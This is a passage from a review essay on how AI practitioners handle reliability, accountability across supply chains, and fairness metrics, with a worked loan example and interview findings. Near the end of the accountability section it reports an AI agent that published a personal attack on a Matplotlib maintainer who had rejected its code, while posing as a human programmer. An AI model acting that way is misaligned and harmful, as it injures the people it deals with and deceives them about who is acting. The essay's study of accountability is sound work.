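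The reference to the whole lifecycle covers a loss of accuracy after release that repeated testing beforehand would miss. One interviewee pointed out that a model built on ten-year-old data does not represent the current risks of a disease. Such a model could give the same answer to the same input every time and still become less accurate each year as patients change.

But a system can also do harm while meeting its specification throughout its life, if the specification is faulty. Vakkuri and colleagues mention Amazon's recruitment AI, which was heavily biased against women because the company had trained it on records of past hires, most of them men. A tool like that could pass a consistency test by giving the same woman's application the same low score every time.

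Efforts to make a system more reliable can make it less fair. A CSIRO interviewee said that medical developers sometimes restrict their data, for example to people from one ethnic group, because this makes it easier to build something that works as intended. The result may be dependable for that group but untested on everyone else. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a conflict between reliability and fairness. The study found that when principles conflicted, teams often chose one over the other instead of having the people affected weigh the value and the risks together.

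Developers are likely to overlook such harms if they think of harm mainly as physical injury. Some interviewees in the five-company study thought their systems could do no direct harm even if they behaved unpredictably, for instance because they only produced business information. In their healthcare study, Vakkuri and colleagues found that developers considered only physical harm relevant and thought none of their three prototypes could cause it. One of these was the speech-based diagnostic tool. If it consistently missed signs of memory illness in people with a certain accent, it would injure nobody directly, but those people might go without treatment.

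Engineers can fairly reply that predictability still helps, because a harm that occurs every time is easier to reproduce and fix than an intermittent one. They can also measure both how often failures happen and how bad they are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They score safety separately, based on whether an agent breaks rules set in advance, such as a requirement to charge customers the correct amount, and how serious each breach is. A harm that no rule covers does not lower the safety score.

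## Whom do practitioners hold accountable when a system does harm?

When an AI system does harm, practitioners often hold someone other than themselves accountable, such as the client who ordered the system, the user who acted on its output or the engineer who worked on the software next. They seldom claim that nobody should answer for it. Academic definitions of accountability also require someone to explain to other people what happened, and the stricter ones require that those people can do something about it.

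### Accountability, responsibility and blame

In an influential 2007 definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that Bovens was thinking of new public bodies in the European Union, but the definition also suits companies. The forum could be a court, a government agency, a professional society or a journalist. Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed by faulty conduct, or their representatives, nearly always belong in the forum too.

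Virginia Dignum's definition of accountability, as Vakkuri and colleagues summarise it, is less demanding. It requires people to explain and justify their decisions and actions to the relevant stakeholders, but it does not mention judgment or consequences. A company could meet it by publishing a frank report on a failure, even if no reader had any power over the company.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a broader split between European writers, who tend to treat accountability as a mechanism, as Bovens does, and American writers, who more often treat it as a virtue, meaning that a person or organisation is open and responsive. A manager who praises a colleague for admitting mistakes is using the second sense, which doesn't require a forum.

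Accountability is easy to confuse with causation, blame and legal liability. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. Suppose such a program fails to recognise a student with dark skin and shuts the student out of an exam. The cause might be a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training data. Cooper and colleagues use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, in which blame requires fault as well as causation. Someone would be to blame only if they had acted badly, for instance by releasing the program without testing it on different skin tones. A company can be legally liable, meaning it must pay compensation or accept a penalty, even if it was not at fault.

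Responsibility can mean a felt obligation, such as an engineer's sense that they must fix a program even if nobody ever asks about it. It can also mean a task that belongs to a role, such as testing. Accountability involves answering to someone else. A university, for example, is accountable if a student can appeal to a panel that can demand an explanation and order a new exam.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) treats accountability as a duty to explain that can exist before anything goes wrong and may lead to punishment later. It favours recording information throughout a system's development and use so that a forum can examine it.

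Most of the interview studies ask about responsibility, but interviewees use the word in different senses. When they call the user responsible, it is hard to tell whether they mean that the user should be careful, is to blame for accidents or has to explain them.

### Leaving the last decision to the user

Of the six interviewees in the five-company study by Vakkuri and colleagues, all but the paper-plant company's technology officer worried that their systems might cause harm. One data scientist dealt with the risk by keeping to contracts and managing projects responsibly. The consultancy's designer wanted a system whose wrong decisions would do no harm, and the vehicle company's head of AI development aimed for one that did less harm than people would in the same situation. The healthcare company's development lead talked to customers about reducing the risk and felt directly responsible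 for the well-being of some of the users.

Once they had taken such steps, the interviewees thought safety was up to the user. Doctors, for example, had to make informed decisions based on the data. The researchers present this as a general view but do not quote anyone on it or say how many of the six held it. They compare it to arguments about firearms, which also put responsibility on whoever uses the product.

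The interviewees mostly saw their own responsibility as delivering what they had promised. This view, combined with their focus on physical injury, left out effects on people who never use the product. The researchers give the example of ordinary drivers who become more cautious, or even erratic, around autonomous vehicles and so confuse the vehicles' software, which the vehicles' users could not prevent by being careful.

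Leaving the last decision to users is also hard to reconcile with what the same interviewees said about transparency. They believed that users lacked the knowledge to benefit from technical details, yet expected them to judge whether the system was right. Vakkuri and colleagues note the tension but do not try to resolve it. The two beliefs are compatible if the user has some other way to check the output. An operator in a paper plant can inspect the dryers, and a doctor who doubts a speech-based test for memory illness can order other tests, but a patient who takes the same test at home has only the result.

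Users also need the power to act on their judgment. One CSIRO interviewee in the study by Sanderson and colleagues worked on autonomous systems and described the rules for drones, which require a remote human pilot to manage every flight. When a drone is following a target automatically, the pilot has to watch it and be ready to switch that function off. The interviewee asked what happens if the pilot flicks the switch "and the system doesn't react". The rules would still treat the pilot as the person in charge. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for a similar problem, in which the person formally responsible lacks the authority to intervene.

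### Clients, colleagues and the next engineer

Practitioners name other parties besides users. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people who build AI systems in Australia, seven each from universities, government and companies. Their work included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The interviewees described a sequence in which laws, employers and clients set the limits, practitioners turned these into working software, and users and the system itself then determined what happened. One interviewee said the firm would do nothing illegal for a client, but otherwise "it's up to the client". Another relied on their company's motto, which praised its ethics, but could not remember what the letters stood for.

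These practitioners did keep some responsibility for themselves. Clients told them what to build but not how, because the clients could not follow the technical choices. One interviewee admitted that developers often make trade-offs "naively" and fail to understand how those trade-offs affect other people. Another said that accountability never came up in discussions with clients, who did not know enough about the algorithms to raise it. In Bovens's terms, such a client is a forum that can impose consequences but does not know what questions to ask the developers.

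Orr and Davis also conclude that practitioners treat machines as responsible parties, but the interviews they quote support a weaker claim. One interviewee imagined having to defend a medical system after a fatal error, and said the developers would explain that they had done a safety analysis and missed the problem because the system was so complicated, not because they were negligent. In this defense, the developers would accept that the system caused the death and deny that anyone was at fault, but they would not hold the machine responsible.

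Nguyen and colleagues analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, who were more explicit about accountability. Thirteen worked in technical roles, seven in law and seven in jobs concerned with AI's place in society, and several were academics. An engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". A computer science professor compared an AI system to a dog that bites someone, in which case the victim sues the owner.

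Staff at one large multinational technology company disagreed about who was responsible for AI. Researchers interviewed 63 of them in 2020 and 2021, including engineers, lawyers and marketing staff, and put the question to them without defining "responsible". Some did not know. Others thought that everyone shared responsibility, that different teams each had a part, or that it belonged to one role, such as the product owner or the chief executive. The most orderly answer was a "chain of custody", in which a record at every stage shows who is responsible, so that a data scientist can always identify the person one link up. In practice, the chain broke when people left or changed teams and nobody took over their systems. Engineers were also reluctant to take back old faults, because fixing them was dull and earned little credit.

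In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) trace much of this to the way engineers build software. Large programs consist of modules, self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. This saves a great deal of effort, but it also encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own module as someone else's work. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects, and found that the engineers' sense of responsibility depended partly on how far they worked from the finished product.

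At the far end was a researcher with a general method for improving machine learning models. Asked about worrying uses, the researcher could think only of ways to abuse any machine learning. One engineer made a comparison with building equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else buys and uses to make gun barrels. (One of Orr and Davis's interviewees had used the same kind of comparison, but at least admitted to making the gun.)

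One engineer built translation demonstrations from existing components. This engineer did not take full responsibility for the underlying software framework, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and held the client who put the service into use ultimately responsible.

Engineers closer to a specific use thought they had more control over its effects, but they did not always want to know more about them. One technical lead worked close to the finished product, making virtual reality software for defence clients. The company chose its customers, but the lead was glad that programme managers dealt with those customers, because this made it possible to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

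The CSIRO scientists interviewed by Sanderson and colleagues disagreed about who is accountable, a topic that came up in 13 of the 21 interviews. One said that whoever creates a technology is as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another thought that this did not apply to projects still in research and development, and a third said that whether a system worked in ten years was "not under our control". One team's experience supported the third view. The team had agreed with a client on the criteria for a system's recommendations, but the client then ignored the recommendations and decided by other criteria. One interviewee said that whoever provided the training data was accountable for it.

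### Whose questions practitioners expect

Interviewees more readily say who is responsible than whom the responsible party must answer to. When they do describe answering to someone, it is usually someone who can hurt them or their company. Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that developers worry more about financial loss and bad publicity than about being unethical as such. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees expected untrustworthy companies to end up in court or lose their users. The CSIRO scientist who disclaimed control over a system's future still answered to other scientists, and recognised one failure as serious, which was to publish a paper whose results nobody else could reproduce.

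The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed also answered to people outside work. One felt awkward telling friends about a job in AI and hearing that AI gets people killed with drones. The engineer worked on general-purpose software and wondered how involved that work was, but couldn't say the friends were wrong. The engineer faced no formal penalty in these conversations, but had to explain something no one at work had asked about.

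Practitioners rarely expect to answer to the people their systems harm. One exception comes from CSIRO, where Indigenous collaborators insisted that they should benefit from building a system, for instance by gaining digital skills, as well as from its results. They could press the point because they were partners in the projects, a position that a rejected job applicant or a student shut out of an exam doesn't have. In Bovens's terms, practitioners already have accountability relationships, and they differ from the ethicists mainly over who belongs in the forum.

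### One exam, four organisations

The exam-monitoring example shows how much this matters when several organisations contribute to a system. Suppose a data provider sells photographs that include few people with dark skin. A cloud company trains a recognition model on the photographs and rents it out. A software firm builds the exam monitor on that model and sets it to end a session after three failed matches. A university buys the monitor, and its staff accept its results. All four decisions contribute to the student losing the exam, and changing any one of them might have prevented it.

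None of the four can see the whole chain. The cloud company may not know that anyone uses its model in exams, and the software firm cannot inspect the photographs. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon", and say that an organisation may understand little about others even one or two steps away. Their argument is conceptual and legal rather than based on interviews, but it fits what Widder and Nafus heard from engineers. Cobbe and colleagues also stress that the organisations are not equals. The cloud company has many customers and hardly depends on any one of them, whereas the software firm may have no product without the model. A small firm that asks how the cloud company tested its model may not get an answer.

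| View | Who should answer for the lost exam | What the student would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees of Vakkuri and colleagues | The university, as the user | An explanation from staff who do not know why the match failed |
| Interviewees of Orr and Davis | The university as client, the developers for their technical choices, and the law for allowing it | Several partial answers |
| "Chain of custody" at the multinational | Each organisation for its own link | A trail to follow, if everyone kept records |
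| Many engineers interviewed by Widder and Nafus | Whoever is closest to the exam | A referral to the university or the software firm |
| CSIRO interviewees of Sanderson and colleagues | The data provider for the photographs; opinions differ on the developers | Depends on whom the student asks |
| Bovens's definition | Any organisation that has to explain itself to a body with power over it | A hearing, if such a body exists |

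European data protection law offers a partial model for the last row. A "controller" is an organisation that controls the processing of personal data and is mainly responsible for it in law. As Cobbe and colleagues explain, the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that several organisations in a chain can be controllers, even if some never have access to the data. Each is generally responsible only for the parts of the processing it influences. Under that approach, the software firm could not avoid responsibility merely by showing that the students' images went straight to the cloud company. But a student could still have to work out which organisation influenced which part of the processing.

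With language models, each organisation in the chain can also add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can see only its own instructions. Two sets of instructions that are harmless separately might produce a biased answer together, and nobody in the chain would have read both.

### Fact or excuse?

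Practitioners who spread responsibility widely are often right that many people contribute to a system and that no one of them controls it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why even the organisation that uses a system may not know its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, some do not realise they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when components interact. A university that buys an exam monitor could face all three problems.

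Widder and Nafus write that the translation engineer's remarks "felt like statements of fact, not attempts to be exculpatory". The engineer had begun the interview by apologising that such a simple project would have little to offer research on ethics. But the engineer had chosen the components, and could have tested the translations for bias or at least attached a warning. Both seemed unnecessary because the engineer believed the next engineer would deal with any problems. That belief, though sincere, could have been wrong, since the next engineer might have assumed that the problems had already been dealt with.

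Engineers can also have more influence than they admit. One team's client wanted "object tracking" software for a garment factory. An engineer who looked through the client's videos saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them whenever they took a break. Her team kept the project at low priority until the client went away. The team acted responsibly in the personal sense, and probably spared the workers some surveillance. Nobody was accountable for the decision, though, because the team never told the client why it had stalled, and another supplier could take the job without hearing about the problem.

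Statistical error is a more respectable excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, it will give about 60 wrong results for every 1,000 patients, and its developers can call each one expected. They are right that they cannot eliminate every mistake, and being wrong about one patient does not prove negligence. But because they know roughly how many mistakes to expect, they can plan for them with a second test or a quick way to challenge a result. It is fair to ask developers who have not done so why they haven't.

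Practitioners and scholars seem to see different parts of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues coded passages from 15 academic papers and their own 27 interviews under the same headings. Unclear or conflicting rules came up in 38 interview passages and 18 from the papers. Practitioners' lack of contact with the standards meant to guide them came up in 20 interview passages and none from the papers. Claims that AI is inevitable or too complex to control, which let companies avoid questions, came up in only four interview passages but 27 from the papers. These counts do not measure how common each problem is, and people who use a convenient argument may not recognise it as one. Still, practitioners who have never seen the rules need a different remedy from those who use complexity as an excuse.

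Saying that responsibility is shared becomes an excuse when the speaker says it instead of explaining what they knew and could have done. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the organisation using the system remains primarily responsible. In the exam example, the data provider knows who is in the photographs. The cloud company can test the model once on behalf of all its customers. The software firm can prevent a failed match from ending the session, and the university can let a member of staff check the student's identity card. Each has its own duty, so if the university fails to provide a human check, the cloud company is no less responsible for failing to test the model.

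Engineers cannot reasonably be expected to foresee every use of a component, and Widder and Nafus criticise ethics checklists for assuming that they can. They would rather people built on the working relationships and partial knowledge they already have. For safety-critical systems, *What's my role?* (2024) recommends deciding in advance which role is responsible for what. That would have helped the translation engineer, who was guessing about the next person's job, but it would do less about companies that benefit from the guesswork. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), by Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, describes how poor records and scattered control create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

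Companies in other industries have used the same defence, blaming suppliers they chose themselves. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus recall that Nike at first denied responsibility for the sweatshop conditions in which its shoes were made, saying a subcontractor ran the factories. A machine learning engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* imagined Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and thought AI developers might similarly say they were "just using someone else's component".

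Accountability is hardest to assign when nobody can identify who operates an AI agent. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, a free program for operating such agents, proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its accounts made it look like a human programmer. For more than a week nobody could find out who was running it, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability.

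Nguyen and colleagues use the case to argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". This is convincing for the agent, which posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code elsewhere. It is less convincing for the case as a whole, because a person had started the agent, and requiring operators to register their agents could have made that person easier to find. The researchers allow for this. By "effort" they mean effort within existing arrangements, and they think new rules or incentives could change most of the conditions they list. Until the operator could be found, the only forum was the open-source community, which could argue about the attack but had nobody to question. By the maintainer's estimate, about a quarter of the comments took the agent's side.

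## What do practitioners mean by fairness, and how do they measure it?

AI ethics principles generally require AI systems to treat people equally, avoid unjust discrimination and include people whom technology tends to leave out. Researchers have turned parts of this into fairness metrics, which measure differences in how a system treats groups of people. Many practitioners have never used one. They are more likely to judge fairness by whether the training data is balanced, whether the system ignores attributes such as sex and race, or whether it is accurate.

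Some unfairness is obvious without a metric, as when exam-monitoring software locks students out because it cannot recognise dark skin. Metrics are more useful when groups get different results and people disagree about whether anything justifies the difference, as often happens with loans.

### Two metrics and 200 loan applicants

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group:

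P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Here P(approved | group A) means the probability that the lender approves a person, given that the person belongs to group A. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among qualified applicants, such as those who would repay the loan:

P(approved | qualified, group A) = P(approved | qualified, group B)

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan. Group A includes 50 qualified applicants, and the lender approves 40 of them plus five unqualified ones. Group B includes 25 qualified applicants, and the lender approves 20 of them plus five unqualified ones.

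| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved (demographic parity) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Qualified applicants approved (equal opportunity) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 75 (7%) |
| Approved applicants who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

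The lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly, since a qualified person has an 80% chance of approval in either group. But it is far from demographic parity, because group B's approval rate is 0.56 times group A's. A better model would not close this gap, since a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 50 people from group A and 25 from group B, a ratio of 0.5.

To equalise the approval rates without approving fewer people in group A, the lender would have to approve 20 more people in group B. Only five of the people it refused in group B are qualified, so at least 15 of the new borrowers would be unable to repay. Approving those five would also violate equal opportunity, because the lender would approve every qualified person in group B but only 80% of those in group A. It could satisfy both metrics by refusing those five and approving 20 unqualified people instead, but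 then none of the new borrowers would be able to repay.

The choice of metric depends largely on why group B has fewer qualified applicants and whether the lender's records are right. If ten of the people in group B whom the lender refused as unqualified could have repaid, the lender would have approved 20 of 35 qualified people, or 57%, rather than the 80% it calculated from its records. It might never discover the error, since it cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

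Other metrics conflict too. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) mentions COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. If its predictions of reoffending are equally reliable for Black and white defendants, its error rates for the two groups cannot also be equal.

A ratio of 0.56 would not prove that the lender had broken the law, nor would a ratio of 0.81 clear it. American hiring guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of possible discrimination, and popular fairness software has adopted the same threshold. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that this erases the legal nuances. Disparate impact is the doctrine that covers practices which look neutral but disadvantage a protected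 group, and an employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it.

### Balanced data and accurate models

Few practitioners start from either formula. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Their recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so they probably reached more people who had given it little thought than most studies do. When asked what fairness meant, 12 people talked about the quality or balance of the data, 10 about how the model behaved, especially towards groups defined by attributes such as gender, and 4 about ethical responsibility more generally. One said it was the "first time I hear about fairness". The interviewers gave a definition and examples to people who did not know the term, and their answers then improved, so the study may overstate how much these people think about fairness at work.

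One researcher, using a Covid-19 dataset as an example, said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". The lender would pass this test because it decides correctly for 87.5% of applicants. It is more accurate for group B than for group A because most people in group B are unqualified, so refusing them is usually correct. A lender that refused everyone in group B would still decide correctly for 160 of the 200 applicants, or exactly 80%.

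A data scientist in finance had a better version of this idea, which was to check whether accuracy differed by gender or age. That check would catch the faulty exam monitor. In the loan example, it would oddly make the lender appear to treat group B better.

The emphasis on data is better justified. An engineer in Ecuador described a model that kept making mistakes about Black people because its American training data did not match the local population. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues heard similar concerns when they interviewed 35 practitioners at ten major companies and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018). Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had tried collecting more training data, the most common remedy. Academic research at the time mostly took the dataset as given and adjusted the algorithm.

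But "balanced" can mean several things. The lender's data is balanced in one sense, because it includes 100 people from each group, yet the results are still unequal. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring told Holstein and colleagues that the model needed examples of African American students scoring highly, which were rare in the data. Adding more essays by African American students would not help much if nearly all of those essays had low scores.

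Some practitioners use the words "fairness" and "bias" without having groups of people in mind. One of Boufaied's interviewees wrote a fairness requirement that a model should predict traffic consistently across all types of road. Another practitioner, in a study of fairness software, gave the example of "bias" from a particular blood pressure monitor. Both are sensible engineering concerns, and either could become an ethical one if, say, the faulty monitor were in a hospital that served mostly poor patients. But a team that has fixed this kind of bias may believe it has dealt with fairness.

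How practitioners understand fairness affects what they measure. Only three of Boufaied's 26 interviewees reported using fairness metrics. Eleven relied on standard performance measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no fairness evaluation, with some overlap between these groups. Holstein and colleagues had similar results in a survey several years earlier. Of the roughly 70 respondents asked, 23% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics.

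### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Another approach is to delete sex, race or a similar attribute from the data. A data scientist in Boufaied's study described meeting the finance department to agree on requirements to keep bias out of a model, such as excluding "special abilities" as a feature. Deletion can fail because other data may act as a proxy for the deleted attribute, meaning that it carries much of the same information. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) quotes a practitioner who realised only after the interviewer mentioned proxies that "just protecting some variables" does not remove all the bias.

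Academics call deleting an attribute such as sex or race from a model's data "fairness through unawareness". Deleting sex, for example, ensures that the model gives the same answer to two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex. But applicants who differ in sex or race usually differ in other recorded ways.

Suppose the lender deletes group membership but keeps each applicant's district. Of the 100 people in group A, 90 live in the north and ten in the south. The numbers are reversed for group B. If the model has learned from past decisions to approve 50% of northerners and 20% of southerners, it will approve 47 people from group A and 23 from group B. The ratio is 0.49, worse than before, even though the model no longer uses group membership.

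An engineer in Boufaied's study removed both gender and city and found the model fairer. Removing city was probably wise, because ethnicity and income often vary by neighbourhood. But occupation and salary are also related to sex, and a lender that deleted everything related to sex would have little left to predict repayment with.

Deleting the attribute altogether also makes the problem harder to detect, because nobody can compare approval rates without knowing who belongs to which group. A team can avoid this by hiding the attribute from the model but keeping it for testing. Many teams, however, never have it. Holstein and colleagues note that school or district policies and privacy law typically stop companies from collecting such details about American schoolchildren. A team that built hiring software tried using a tool to estimate applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet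 addresses, but found it too buggy to use.

The team was right to be careful. If such a tool put 20% of the applicants in each group into the other group, regardless of who got a loan, the measured approval rates would be 41% and 29% instead of 45% and 25%. The measured ratio would be 0.71 instead of 0.56, so the lender would look fairer than it was.

### Running every metric

Balayn and colleagues studied what practitioners do when they have fairness metrics. They gave 30 people a dataset and asked them to work out whether a hospital could predict which patients would return within 30 days. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, which are open-source toolkits for measuring and reducing unfairness. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one and then did a similar task with it.

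The toolkits helped the novices, who rarely thought about fairness in the first task but in the second discussed how their model's outputs might be unfair and began comparing metrics. Still, six of the ten novices ran every metric in the toolkit without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the hospital. Four of the nine participants with somewhat more experience did the same, as did two of the 11 with the most. They declared a model satisfactory once certain metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values.

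The loan example shows why this is risky. A toolkit could calculate every row of the table in seconds. A developer who did not know what the rows meant could then cite the matching 80% figures to call the lender fair, or cite 0.56 to call it unfair, with accurate figures in either case.

More experienced participants often worried about this themselves. One said that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". Another was more hopeful and thought the toolkits mainly helped because their many options made people realise how difficult fairness is. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits affected how much participants thought about harms beyond a model's outputs, such as whether the hospital should use the prediction at all. Experience seemed to matter more than which toolkit people used. The groups were too small for the exact proportions to mean much, and the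 researchers had recruited some participants through the toolkits' own online channels.

Toolkits can also change the problem practitioners try to solve. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports on industry practitioners who were asked to think aloud while they worked with toolkits. Balayn and colleagues cite it among studies in which participants often altered their task inappropriately to fit what the software could do. For instance, a team that wants to predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital might predict only whether the stay will be long or short, because many metrics expect a yes-or-no answer. The metrics would then not show if a model underestimated one group's long stays by a week.

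According to Deng and colleagues, companies now use toolkits more widely, but the tools are still poorly adapted to particular applications. Madaio, Chen and colleagues, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, describe a similar weakness in general-purpose fairness checklists, which can be too vague to use until a team adapts them.

### Fairness to artists and to listeners

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on music, shopping or job sites, have to divide attention among many parties who want different things, whereas a loan decision mainly affects one applicant at a time. Jessie Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), draws on five studies with more than 100 users, providers, practitioners and fairness experts, including studies of Spotify and of Kiva, a site where people fund small loans. Smith points out that a job recommender and a book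 recommender might use a similar metric for quite different purposes.

Suppose independent artists supply 40% of the songs on a music service but get 10% of its recommendations. An artist might call that gap unfair, which is similar to the reasoning behind demographic parity. The company might reply that independent songs get only 10% of plays, so the recommendations match demand. This is closer to equal opportunity, with popularity in place of qualification. But people seldom play songs they haven't come across, so low demand may partly result from the lack of recommendations. The company doesn't know how popular these songs would be if it recommended them more, just as the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

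Listeners also have a claim to fair treatment. If the company raised the independent artists' share to 40%, some listeners would discover music they loved and others would get worse recommendations. People with unusual tastes might already be getting worse recommendations than everyone else, and a fairness metric for artists would not measure this.

For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 21 experts from universities and industry about how companies evaluate fairness in practice, using recommender systems as their case study. The experts described having to balance competing interests, lacking power or access, and needing to win colleagues' support. These constraints led to "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a result that is good enough. Smith and colleagues call the path from constraints to satisficing "pragmatic fairness" and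 look for ways to improve evaluations within those constraints.

Their approach is realistic, since a company that waited for a perfect metric would never evaluate anything. The hard part is deciding who judges whether a result is good enough. In the dissertation, Smith notes that the users a system affects rarely help set its fairness goals. A music company could settle on a standard that satisfied its engineers, managers and lawyers without consulting any artists.

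### When the output is text or a picture

Demographic parity and equal opportunity both apply to systems that make decisions, such as approving or refusing a loan. Equal opportunity also requires a record of who was qualified. A chatbot answering a question usually makes no such decision, and there is often no single correct answer to compare with its own.

Researchers distinguish allocative harms, in which people lose out on money or opportunities, from representational harms, in which a system portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Holstein and colleagues found that practitioners working on search, chatbots and image captions often faced representational harms, while academic metrics mostly covered allocative ones. One team's software kept labelling pictures of female doctors as nurses. The team fixed this by replacing both labels with "healthcare professional", which made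 the captions less insulting but also less informative.

One search team's image results for "CEO" consisted mostly of white men. The team could have aimed to match the actual share of chief executives who are women, or to show as wide a variety of people as possible. When it tested changes, many users objected that the company was "manipulating" results they regarded as an objective view of society. One of Balayn's participants expected the public to react similarly if a company admitted to changing some of a model's decisions afterwards to make them fairer.

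These examples predate the current generation of chatbots and image generators, but the same choice arises when someone asks a model for a hundred pictures of a doctor. Counting how many show women is easier than deciding how many should, because the target could be half, women's share of a country's doctors, or women's share of the doctors in the training data.

One of Boufaied's interviewees, who worked on chatbots, tested for fairness by sending the same query on behalf of Christians and Muslims. "When results are equal, then we say Chatbot is fair," the interviewee said. This works well where religion should make no difference, such as advice about a bank loan, but badly for requests like a religious holiday menu, where identical answers would be useless to at least one of the users. Because chatbots' answers vary from one run to the next, a tester would also need to repeat each query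 many times before attributing any difference to religion.

The same interviewee described rewording queries and picking the versions that made the chatbot least sensitive to attributes such as religion. That could help users if the team built the chosen wording into the product. If the team used it only in the test, the chatbot would pass because the team had picked the questions it handled best, and users who phrased their questions differently would have no protection.

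### With and without a number

Balayn and colleagues point out that fairness metrics generally assume equal results are desirable and don't account for how differently the same result can affect different people. A refused loan may inconvenience one applicant and cause another to lose their home. Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, discusses the broader criticism that such methods suit an ideal world and are of little use where injustice is built into society. In the loan example, neither metric shows whether group B has fewer qualified applicants because earlier lenders refused their parents.

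Companies can also improve their score on a fairness measure without treating anyone better. If the lender discouraged 45 unqualified people in group B from applying, that group's approval rate would rise from 25% to 45%, matching group A's, even though the lender made no additional loans. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) lists gaming fairness measures among the ways toolkits can fail in industry, along with misreading the definitions and obscuring who is accountable.

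Some practitioners therefore prefer not to use numbers. One of Boufaied's interviewees called fairness "more of an ethical term" and had no way of quantifying it. A technical manager who worked on educational software told Holstein and colleagues that the team looked at the software's effects on students rather than checking individual models for unfairness. The team expected these effects to differ between groups, as a drug's effects do. This is a serious alternative to parity and probably better for teaching, but the team would still need to measure what students in each group had learned.

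Teams that don't measure fairness tend to learn about unfairness from the people it has already affected. Just over half of Holstein's survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. A software engineer who worked on image classification said that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Relying on complaints favours groups with the time and the audience to make them. It also doesn't help a rejected loan applicant, who sees one refusal and can't tell that the lender approves 45% of one group and 25% of another.

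Numbers and examples also help staff persuade their colleagues. A manager who worked on a translation system wanted a way to tell whether a complaint was a one-off or part of a larger problem. The manager said a hundred examples of the same mistake would make it much easier to get enough people in the company to accept the problem and solve it.

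## Which principles do practitioners put first?

Privacy ranks at or near the top in most surveys of what practitioners think about AI ethics. Fairness varies much more in rank, from one of the most common choices to joint last of eight, partly because researchers have asked different questions: which principles practitioners would choose, how important each one is, which ones they know about, and what is wrong with their employers' software.

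### Choosing, rating and trading off

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked three groups about their priorities in three ways. After excluding people who had failed more than one attention check, they kept 516 of the 743 American adults selected to match the census, 607 of the 755 American crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 140 of the 175 AI practitioners.

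Respondents first picked the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a list of 12. Someone choosing at random would pick any given value 42% of the time. In the census-matched group, 76% picked safety, and over 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than this group, but picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

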